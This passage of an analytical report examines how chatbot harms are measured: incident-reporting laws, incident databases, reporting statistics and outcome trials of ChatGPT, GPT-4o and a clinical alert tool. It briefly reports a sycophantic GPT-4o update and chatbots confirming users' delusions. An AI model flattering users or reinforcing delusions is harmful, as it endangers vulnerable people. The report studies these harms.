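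But Article 73 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for these. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates. The rules for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The rules for AI built into products that have their own safety laws will apply from August 2, 2028. An online copy of the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, still gives August 2, 2026, as the start of incident reporting, but the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before the postponed rules apply. Even then, a general-purpose chatbot that people happen to confide in is probably not a high-risk system.

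A separate, more relevant duty in Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting such duties, gives providers up to ten days to make a first report after learning that their model was involved in a death.

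| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Applies from | Would a suicide after a chat count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | January 2026 | Almost certainly not |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | January 2027 | Almost certainly not |
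| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or the AI Office | 10 days for a death | In practice, probably December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the chatbot is a high-risk system |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Without undue delay (10 days for a death under the code) | August 2025 | Plausibly, if the model contributed |

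The condition in the last row is difficult because a provider that denies its system caused a harm may see nothing to report. OpenAI, for example, denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to act legal, the Commission has tried to make reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The duty to report also depends on whether the provider knows about the death. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never looks for harm to its users may never have to report any. The European duty to "keep track of" incidents might require companies to do more to find them.

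### California's count of crisis referrals

Another California law passed in 2025, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship with them. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

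The number of referrals is a process measure, and a poor one unless operators also report how many conversations called for a referral. Suppose that one operator gives a referral in 10% of the 600,000 conversations in which its users disclose suicidal thoughts, and another does so in all 20,000 of its own. The first would report 60,000 referrals and the second 20,000, so the first would look three times as active.

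A change in the count from one year to the next would be just as hard to interpret. The count could fall because fewer users were in distress, or because the operator's classifier had become worse at detecting distress. It could rise because the chatbot referred the same users repeatedly, so a single user in Adam Raine's position could account for dozens of referrals in an annual report.

The state could make the figure more useful by also asking for the number of users who received a referral and the number who disclosed suicidal thoughts. It could then calculate a referral rate, but it would still not know whether anyone called.

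### What the public can see

No official summary of incidents reported under these laws seems to exist yet. California exempts the individual reports from its public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The Office of Emergency Services must instead produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information. The State of California's web page for these annual reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none so far and gives January 1, 2027, as the first due date. New York's incident reports are also confidential, and its first summary is due a year after California's.

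Until then, the main public sources are databases that rely heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and had 1,365 incidents in a recent copy. It includes alleged harm and near harm in which an AI system is implicated, so a suicide after a chat with an AI system would qualify. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches news reports from around the world. The monitor's definition of an incident also includes harm to a person's health that an AI system contributed to indirectly.

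The databases can therefore include deaths that American developers don't have to report, but only if someone makes them public. A death is much more likely to be listed if the family sues the company than if they grieve in private. Entries also differ greatly in scope. One incident listed by the OECD monitor is a Danish study that searched the records of thousands of psychiatric patients, while other entries concern a single person. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that such collections allow little more than a count of news events by type and severity. The count may rise because AI is doing more harm or because journalists are writing more about it.

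### Comparing known incidents with the law

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines 480 entries from the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026, for signs that companies had done what European and American rules call for. The sample excludes scams, misinformation and other cases less relevant to that question. The study used automated keyword searches, together with details such as who had detected the incident. It found no evidence of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents serious enough to fall under Article 73 of the EU AI Act.

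This doesn't mean that companies broke the law in 82.9% of cases. Nearly all the incidents happened before Article 73 could have applied, and many companies had no reason to follow it. A confidential report to a regulator also wouldn't appear in a news story. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that when public evidence is missing, the company may have done nothing or may have acted without anyone outside seeing it. Their result is better evidence that the public can learn little about companies' responses than of what companies did.

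They also found that companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. Of the 24, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the EU's rule on monitoring after release, compared with 5.3% of the others. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the researchers used how an incident was detected as one sign of compliance.

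The 5% probably underestimates how many problems companies notice, since a problem that a company finds and fixes quietly won't reach the database. In a study of generative AI cloud services, by contrast, people reported 38.3% of incidents, which suggests that automated monitors caught most of the others. But those were production incidents, presumably including many technical faults, which are easier for software to detect than a user's worsening delusion. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which cites this study, concludes that some harms can come to light only if the people affected report them.

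Sidhu and colleagues also compared the definitions in laws and databases and found no agreement on whether an incident must involve actual harm or may include a near miss. The AI Act's definition mostly covers harm that has occurred, SB 53 includes deception by a model before any harm occurs, and the AI Incident Database accepts near harm more generally. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for this. For a chatbot, a near miss might be a conversation in which it gave a suicidal user dangerous information and the user survived. Such cases are probably far more common than deaths and could reveal the same faults.

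Regulators also have not settled how to count incidents. The sycophantic GPT-4o update could count as one incident, because it had one cause, or as thousands, because it affected many users in different ways. The flagged messages in the Raine lawsuit could count as hundreds of warnings or as one incident that lasted for months. Two companies with identical products could report very different numbers if they counted differently.

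### Finding a signal without a denominator

Drug regulators have long worked with this kind of data. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports of suspected side effects, but the reports don't show how many people took the drug or how many had the side effect and told no one. Regulators can still check whether a suspected side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug.

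A common measure for this is the reporting odds ratio. It divides the odds that a report about one product concerns a particular problem by the same odds for all the other products. Suppose that a database holds 1,800 reports about chatbots:

| | Reports of a crisis | Reports of other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| All other products | 50 | 1,450 | 1,500 |

reporting odds ratio = (30 ÷ 270) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,450) ≈ 3.2

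A ratio of 1 would mean that crises made up the same share of reports about Product A as of reports about the other products. The 95% interval here runs from about 2.0 to 5.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. An investigator should read the 30 reports and ask the company for more data.

But the ratio doesn't show that Product A is more dangerous. Suppose Product A has 10 million users and the other products together also have 10 million. Product A then has three crisis reports per million users, while the others have five. Its ratio is high only because its users complain much less about everything else. If more of them reported billing errors, the ratio would fall without the product becoming any safer.

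Publicity can distort the ratio too. If a widely covered lawsuit had doubled crisis reports about Product A, there would have been only 15 without it. The ratio would then have been 1.6, with an interval from about 0.9 to 2.9, which is compatible with no difference. People in distress may also prefer one product because it is warmer or more patient, and its users would then report more crises even if the product caused none of them.

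### When reports justify an alarm

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, describe a test for finding groups of people who experience more harm from a system than its other users. The test makes explicit the assumptions about who reports harm. Besides the reports, it requires only the share of users who belong to each group.

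Suppose that teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users, and that the test establishes that they account for at least 25% of crisis reports. They are then overrepresented by a factor of 2.5. This could mean that they suffer more harm, or that they and their parents are quicker to report it. The researchers separate the two with a simple bound:

relative risk ≥ overrepresentation among reports ÷ greatest plausible over-reporting

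Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average for all users. Over-reporting is the group's number of reports per harmful event, also divided by the average. If teenagers have 2.5 times the average number of reports per user, and each of their cases leads to at most 1.25 times as many reports as the average case, their risk is at least 2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2 times the average. If parents make their cases 2.5 times as likely to be reported, the lower bound is 1, and the reports are no evidence of extra risk. Readers can't tell from the reports which assumption is right, but they can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

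The test can run continuously as reports arrive. Someone who checked an ordinary statistical test after every report would eventually get a false alarm by chance. Dai and colleagues avoid this by requiring stronger evidence to account for the repeated checks and the number of groups.

They tried three versions on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% overall chance of a false alarm. All three versions identified men aged 18 to 29 as the first group at higher risk. Depending on the version and the threshold, this took 34 to 111 reports and happened between February 22 and April 20.

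That is fast, but the researchers already knew the answer, and they tested myocarditis because doctors' case studies had drawn attention to it. The result shows how quickly reports could have confirmed a suspicion and identified the people most at risk, but not that the test would have found an unexpected side effect among thousands of others.

For chatbots, the share of users in each group may be the hardest figure to get. Health agencies knew roughly how many people of each age had been vaccinated, but only the companies have data on their chatbots' users, and they often have to guess users' ages. An outside organization could run the test only if companies published their estimates of these shares.

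Dai and colleagues have since proposed a broader system they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. In their example for ChatGPT, users submit conversations with comments. If the reports show that a new model is dangerously sycophantic, OpenAI restores the old one and investigates why its tests missed the problem.

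Unlike thumbs-down ratings, the system could also accept reports from a user's friends and family, who may notice a delusion that the user doesn't and can report a death. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They recognize that many people might never hear of such a system or bother to use it, and that others might submit false reports.

Analyzing reports together matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards individual complaints to banks, which must reply, but the researchers know of no further enforcement or legislation that has resulted from patterns in its database. The American vaccine reporting system, by contrast, looks for side effects that appear unusually often across many reports, and has found several that way. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive,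 but a company that answered each complaint about its chatbot separately could easily miss patterns across them.

### Do the reports get back to developers?

In California and New York, AI developers send incident reports to a state office, which may share them with other parts of government and must summarize them for the governor and lawmakers. Developers could use the information in these reports, but neither law's section on reporting requires the office to send them an analysis or a comparison with their competitors.

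The annual summary would give developers weak feedback, because it is anonymized and lacks the individual results and demanding comparators that were associated with larger gains in the Cochrane review. It may also cover very few incidents, because the definition is narrow and only a handful of companies train such large models.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This could help a state notice similar incidents in other states. But states would share the reports only with one another, so a developer would still not learn that a competitor had already found and fixed the same fault.

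Companies that run their own reporting systems would get the information directly and in enough detail to act on it, but they could also ignore it. Dai and colleagues describe a project in which the Mozilla Foundation collected data from volunteers on YouTube recommendations they regretted. The recommendation algorithm was responsible for a disproportionate share of the regretted videos. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm because of the findings.

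The EU's AI Office may be in the best position to give developers useful feedback. It receives incident reports from the providers of the most capable models, including the corrective measures they are considering. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, which would include ChatGPT and Claude. It could therefore tell each company how its record compared with the best of the others and which remedies those others had tried. A fair comparison would also require the number of conversations in which each kind of incident could have occurred, but the reporting duty in Article 55 mentions only incidents and possible remedies.

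## Trials and patient records that follow chatbot users

In an outcome study, researchers choose a group of people first and then record what happens to all of them. Incident reports start from a harm that somebody noticed, so they leave out everyone who came to no harm. Several teams have now run outcome studies on chatbot users, or on patients whose clinicians used an AI tool. Most of these studies compare ways of using a chatbot, so they are only indirect evidence on whether a particular safety behavior works. Developers also replace models about as quickly as researchers can publish results about them.

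### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks in fall 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal and open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

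Neither the way of talking nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect. But participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes on average.

Because participants were randomly assigned to versions, the lack of a difference is good evidence that no version was much better or worse than the others. But how long people talked wasn't randomized, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT made heavy users lonelier or lonely people turned to it more. It also can't show whether ChatGPT is good or bad for people overall, because every participant used it.

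The trial could also have missed small effects. A common rule of thumb is:

smallest difference a trial is likely to detect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ people per group)

The smallest difference the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting was 0.22 standard deviations between ways of talking, with roughly 327 people using each. Between two single conditions with 109 people each, it was 0.38. Adjusting for participants' starting scores would make the trial more sensitive, but it could still easily have missed an effect as small as 0.15 standard deviations, the average benefit of progress feedback for psychotherapy clients.

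Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, that voice users had better well-being once the researchers accounted for how long people used ChatGPT. This difference may not be a benefit of voice, because the adjustment undoes some of the randomization. Random assignment made the voice and text groups alike at the start, but the version people received could affect how long they used it. People who typed for half an hour a day may therefore differ from people who spoke for half an hour a day in ways that also affect loneliness.

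The companion paper also covers ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness and dependence. It also surveyed over 4,000 users and linked their answers to their accounts, so it could compare their conversations with what they reported about themselves. Very heavy users showed more signs of dependence, as in the trial. This makes the association more credible but doesn't explain it, since lonely people could be the heaviest users in both groups. The survey sample was also skewed, because users chose whether to answer and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although the voice mode that interested the researchers had started on phones.

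### The break reminders that had to wait

The trial gave the researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to the New York Times investigation of OpenAI, they weren't sure how hard to push the product team to adopt it. Three employees said some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

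The case for reminders rested on the association between heavy ChatGPT use and worse outcomes. Skeptics reasonably doubted that heavy use was the cause. If loneliness leads to heavy use, sending people away from ChatGPT may not help them. That doubt was a reason to run a randomized trial of the reminders.

A month after the study came out, OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, based partly on an A/B test that measured users' approval but not their well-being. Different employees may have made the two decisions, but the company seems to have held evidence of possible harm to a higher standard than evidence that people liked the product.

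Who delivered the message may also have mattered. The Cochrane review associated larger gains with a champion whom recipients already knew, and researchers who are unsure how hard to push don't seem to fit that role.

### Three in four people followed the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has tested what people do after a single conversation with a chatbot. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked with it about hobbies.

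Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants completed a follow-up survey, compared with 41.3% who did so in the trial of crisis referrals on Koko. Among those who had received personal advice, 75.6% reported following it, as did 62% of even those who rated their problem as very severe. These are self-reports, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

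The advice made no lasting difference to well-being, which the researchers measured by combining scores from several questionnaires. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt worse than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the two groups differed by 0.02 points (interval −0.07 to 0.04).

People who followed the advice did improve more than people who didn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, where 59.5% followed some advice. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better a few weeks later. It is also hard to find a comparison without advice, because GPT-4o gave suggestions even in the hobby group. As in the MIT trial, everyone used a chatbot.

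Luettgau and colleagues also looked for participants whose symptoms of depression or anxiety clearly worsened. About 6% to 8% of participants in each condition got worse, with no sign of a difference between conditions. But the control group probably had around 250 people, so the trial would probably have failed to detect an increase from 7% to 9% caused by the advice.

This trial comes closer to testing a safety behavior than the trial at OpenAI did. Half of the participants who received personal advice talked to a version of GPT-4o with detailed safety instructions based on methods from psychological therapy, and the other half talked to a version with minimal safety instructions. The detailed instructions led GPT-4o to make slightly fewer suggestions, but did not change how many people followed the advice, how people felt, or how often GPT-4o wrote something harmful.

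Such instructions may still be useful. Only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, and they occurred in just 22 people's conversations. If the detailed instructions had halved the number of people affected, the split might have been about 15 to 7, which is hard to distinguish from chance. A separate classifier also flagged these messages, and GPT-4o rewrote them before anyone saw them. The trial therefore compared two sets of safety instructions after another safeguard had removed most of the harm they could have prevented. The participants also weren't in crisis, when the wording of a reply might matter most.

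### Five days of relationship advice

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a longer study of advice, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot with no information about them, one with a memory of the earlier sessions, or one with a summary of their answers to a long survey. Of the 1,107 people who started, 992 completed every session and remained in the analysis.

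Personalization had no significant effect on how close people felt to the chatbot, how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it, or whether they regretted sharing information. Over the week, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated use, which is plausible, but their comparison over time had no control group. People may also have become used to the questionnaires, or the later topics may have suited the chatbot better. A control group that answered the same questions without using a chatbot every day would have been needed to isolate the effect of repetition.

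Most worryingly, participants in two of the groups ended the week less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. In the group whose chatbot had the survey answers, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. This group was 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than people whose chatbot had no information about them. A similar difference for friends could have been due to chance.

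A company would probably never learn of such an effect from complaints or ratings, because few people would think to report that they feel less like calling a friend. The study measured attitudes after five days, so it doesn't show that anyone asked their friends for less advice.

In a pilot for the study with 119 people, the researchers saw the chatbot escalate the emotional content of some conversations. They added instructions against this and checked internally that the instructions worked. They then used the instructions with every group in the main study, so the results can't show whether this safety behavior helped anyone.

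The first day's results are somewhat encouraging for developers who want to test instructions like these. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, but people were 0.35 standard deviations less inclined to follow its advice than that of the chatbot without a memory. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may be because personalized chatbots were given different instructions. If so, changing a chatbot's instructions can alter people's reactions enough for a trial of about 1,000 people to detect the difference.

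### Fewer errors, but not clearly healthier patients

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they can ignore the advice. The alert is a safety behavior meant to protect the patient, who never sees it.

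*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access to the tool. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have shown, so the researchers could compare similar visits with and without a visible alert. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

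A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit to ask how they felt.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a second trial, whose main outcome was patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They again randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool, and experts decided which patients had treatment failure within 14 days. The error rates in the table are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues published.

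| Measure | Without visible alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error (Korom and colleagues) | about 35% | about 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error (Korom and colleagues) | about 57% | about 49% |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days (Korom and colleagues) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Treatment failure within 14 days (Agweyu and colleagues) | 2.0% | 2.2% |

Neither difference in patients' outcomes was statistically significant. The physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better. Many illnesses in primary care improve even after imperfect treatment, so avoiding thousands of errors may prevent little illness in the following week or two. Penda would have needed answers from about 24,000 patients per group to reliably detect a drop from 4.3% to 3.8%. It had fewer than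 8,000 because more than 60% of patients didn't respond.

The error rates may also exaggerate the improvement in care. The physicians judged written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters instead of 490 by the end of the study, so some of the reduction in errors may come from better documentation of the same treatment. The physicians also often disagreed with one another about errors. In the second trial, experts again rated the notes and treatment plans higher with the tool, but the researchers found no difference in correct antibiotic use for fever or in treatment for high blood pressure.

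Asking patients about their care can also be misleading, because they may be satisfied with a wrong decision, just as users may give a thumbs-up to a flattering chatbot. In an unplanned analysis, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. The first group may have been pleased to get the drug they wanted.

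#### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

In the second trial, treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). These differences could matter a great deal because the groups were very uneven in size within clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, and another contributed 90 with it and 585 without.

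An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Treatment failure with the tool | Treatment failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 44 of 1,400 (3.1%) | 32 of 1,400 (2.3%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because it is used for more of the sicker patients. A developer who looked only at the totals would draw the wrong conclusion. The adjusted estimate for Penda corresponds to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't rule out a modest one.

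#### Alerts that clinicians ignored

An alert can help only if the clinician acts on it. In the first weeks of Penda's rollout, clinicians left serious concerns unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, and those who could see the alerts did so almost as often as those who couldn't. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as champions, offered coaching, and sent each clinician their rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't.

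The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% before this campaign, which could have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from feedback to the clinicians rather than from GPT-4o. But Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, and did not assign the coaching at random, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed.

In the second trial, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and rated about 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. Stronger encouragement might have led to a larger effect, but the trial would then have tested the encouragement as well as the alerts.

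Individual cases seem much clearer. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer at Penda credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. In the study by Korom and colleagues, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician without access to the tool. It was running in shadow mode, so the clinician couldn't see the several red alerts it had produced.

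These stories suggest how the tool could save a life, but they don't show how often it does. In the second trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to the hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events. Even so, the Penda studies are the best of this group for judging a safety behavior, because researchers varied the alert and followed the patients it was supposed to protect.

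### What psychiatric staff wrote down in Denmark

The trials mostly involved people who were not seriously ill. Researchers at Aarhus University and its hospital studied a more vulnerable group, using the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region from September 2022 to June 2025. They searched for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" to find patients whose chatbot use seemed to have affected their illness.

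Aarhus University's *New research* identified 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. The most common problems involved delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and some patients' mania may have worsened. Other patients seemed to use chatbots in helpful ways, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

These records have an advantage over almost everything a company can collect because they contain mental health professionals' descriptions of how patients were doing. They could include a patient who never complained to OpenAI, never sued and rated every conversation highly. The researchers also didn't need an AI company's cooperation to find the records.

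But the count doesn't give a rate of harm among chatbot users, because many of the 54,000 patients may never have used a chatbot. Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, which coincidentally matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. OpenAI's figure covers signs in the conversations of all kinds of users, while the Danish figure covers apparent harm among psychiatric patients.

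To calculate a rate, the researchers would need to know how many patients used chatbots and what share of harmful cases the staff recorded. If 5,400 patients used one and the 38 records covered only a tenth of the harmful cases, there would be 380 cases, or 7% of users. If 27,000 patients used one and the 38 records covered every case, the rate would be 0.14%, one-fiftieth as high.

Staff probably missed many cases, because they had little reason to ask about chatbots and patients might not mention them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". The records start two months before ChatGPT was released, and the number of notes about potentially harmful use rose over time. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. Growing use of chatbots would also raise the number, even if the risk to each user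 stayed the same.

The cause is just as uncertain. Østergaard's explanation is that a chatbot could strengthen a delusion by agreeing with it. But a person whose delusions are already getting worse may talk to a chatbot about them, and the clinician may see the patient only afterward. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown a direct causal link. Stronger evidence would come from comparing patients who started using chatbots with similar patients who didn't, but staff don't routinely record which patients use them.

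Østergaard argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness and urges clinicians to discuss them with patients. The advice to clinicians is easier to defend on this evidence, because asking about chatbots takes little time and the answers would help fill the gap in the records. To call chatbots risky for this group as a whole, researchers would also have to weigh the harmful cases against the helpful ones.

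The records' main weakness for a developer is that they contain clinicians' notes, not the conversations. A note might mention that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's delusion, but a developer could rarely tell from it which model the patient used, whether ChatGPT had recommended help, or what ChatGPT wrote when the patient declined. The study gives developers a good reason to look for safeguards that have failed, but they can't use it to identify one.

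### Results for models that developers have replaced

Luettgau and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 and published their results 18 months later, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. The second Penda trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025. Its results appeared on June 26, 2026, the same day as *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement by the British research center NIHR Birmingham BRC. The first Penda study came out about three months after its last visit, but OpenAI already had more capable models by then.

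A delay matters less for findings about people than for findings about a model's replies. People's willingness to follow a chatbot's advice probably won't disappear with the next release. By contrast, Luettgau and colleagues' estimate that 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful describes one version of GPT-4o, with a particular set of instructions and group of users.

The results from Penda fall in between. Agweyu and colleagues call them a benchmark for one moment, because newer models are likely to reason better. Penda can easily switch AI Consult to a newer model, which might give more accurate alerts. But clinicians ignored many of the old model's good alerts, and most patients recovered without the alerts, so a better model alone may not change the result much.

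The Danish records cover almost three years and many models, so a new release doesn't make them obsolete. For the same reason, they can't show whether any change to the models made chatbots safer.

A developer doesn't have to repeat a whole trial for every new model. It could take conversations from the original trial, with participants' consent, and have the new model answer the same messages, a method OpenAI uses in Deployment Simulation. If the replies were similar to the original model's, the old result would probably still be useful. If they differed in ways that might affect people, such as giving bolder advice or fewer referrals, the developer would know which part of the trial to run again.

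## How a company could test one safeguard on real outcomes

Suppose an AI company's chatbot gives suicidal users the number of a crisis line. The company has designed a new version that would also ask what is stopping them from getting in touch, respond to that worry, and offer to open a text chat with the line. The company plans to give this feature to everyone. It has some reason to think the feature will help, because a short exercise of this kind seemed to increase the use of crisis services in the Koko trial. The company can find out whether the feature works by randomly choosing which users get it first.

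### Launching in random order

In a stepped-wedge trial, everyone starts with the old version, and groups switch to the new one on different dates, in random order, until all have it. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) traces the term to a trial in the Gambia, where teams introduced hepatitis B vaccination in 17 steps, 10 to 12 weeks apart.

For the referral, the company could randomly divide users who have agreed to take part into four groups:

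| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | New | New | New | New |
| B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

Users would enter the study the first time they disclosed suicidal thoughts during these five months. They would get the version their group had at the time and keep it for a week. They would then answer a short survey about whether they had contacted a crisis line, a doctor or a therapist. Each person would experience only one version, which matters because the effects of one version can carry over when people experience both, as Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015) warn in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*.

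The company should compare people who entered in the same month. Suppose that a public campaign raises help-seeking with the old referral by one percentage point a month, from 10% in month 1, and that the new referral adds two points in any month. If the groups are equally large, people with the old version average 11% over the whole study and people with the new version average 15%. That four-point gap is twice the true effect, because most people with the new version entered later.

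This design suits a company that already plans to launch the feature, and many companies release features gradually anyway to catch faults. If the order of release isn't random, the company misses a good chance to measure the feature's effect. Brown and Lilford give the example of Sure Start, a British program for deprived areas. The government ruled out a trial that would have denied the program to some areas, but it introduced the local programs in six waves between 1999 and 2003. A random order would have been a fair way to decide which areas went first, and would have given researchers a sound comparison.

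Promising everyone the new version can also help recruit participants. *Effect of an Intersectoral Telemedicine Intervention on Hospitalization in Nursing Home Patients* used a staggered design partly for this reason. A company that doesn't need a gradual launch could instead run an ordinary trial with two equal groups and then launch for everyone, which is simpler and requires fewer people.

### How many people the study needs

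For a trial with two equal groups, the number of people in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of people with the outcome under the old and new versions. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (the trial's power).

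Suppose that the new referral raises the share of people who seek help from 10% to 12%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1056) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

Now suppose that it lowers the share who die within a year from 0.10% to 0.08%:

n = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.000799) / 0.0002² ≈ 350,000

Both are changes of one-fifth, but detecting the second takes about 90 times as many people, because the group size needed depends on how many events occur. With 3,800 people per group, about 380 would seek help with the old version and 460 with the new one. Researchers would need a far larger group to see a similar number of deaths. Detecting a drop in hospital treatment for self-harm from 1.0% to 0.8% falls in between, at about 35,000 people per group.

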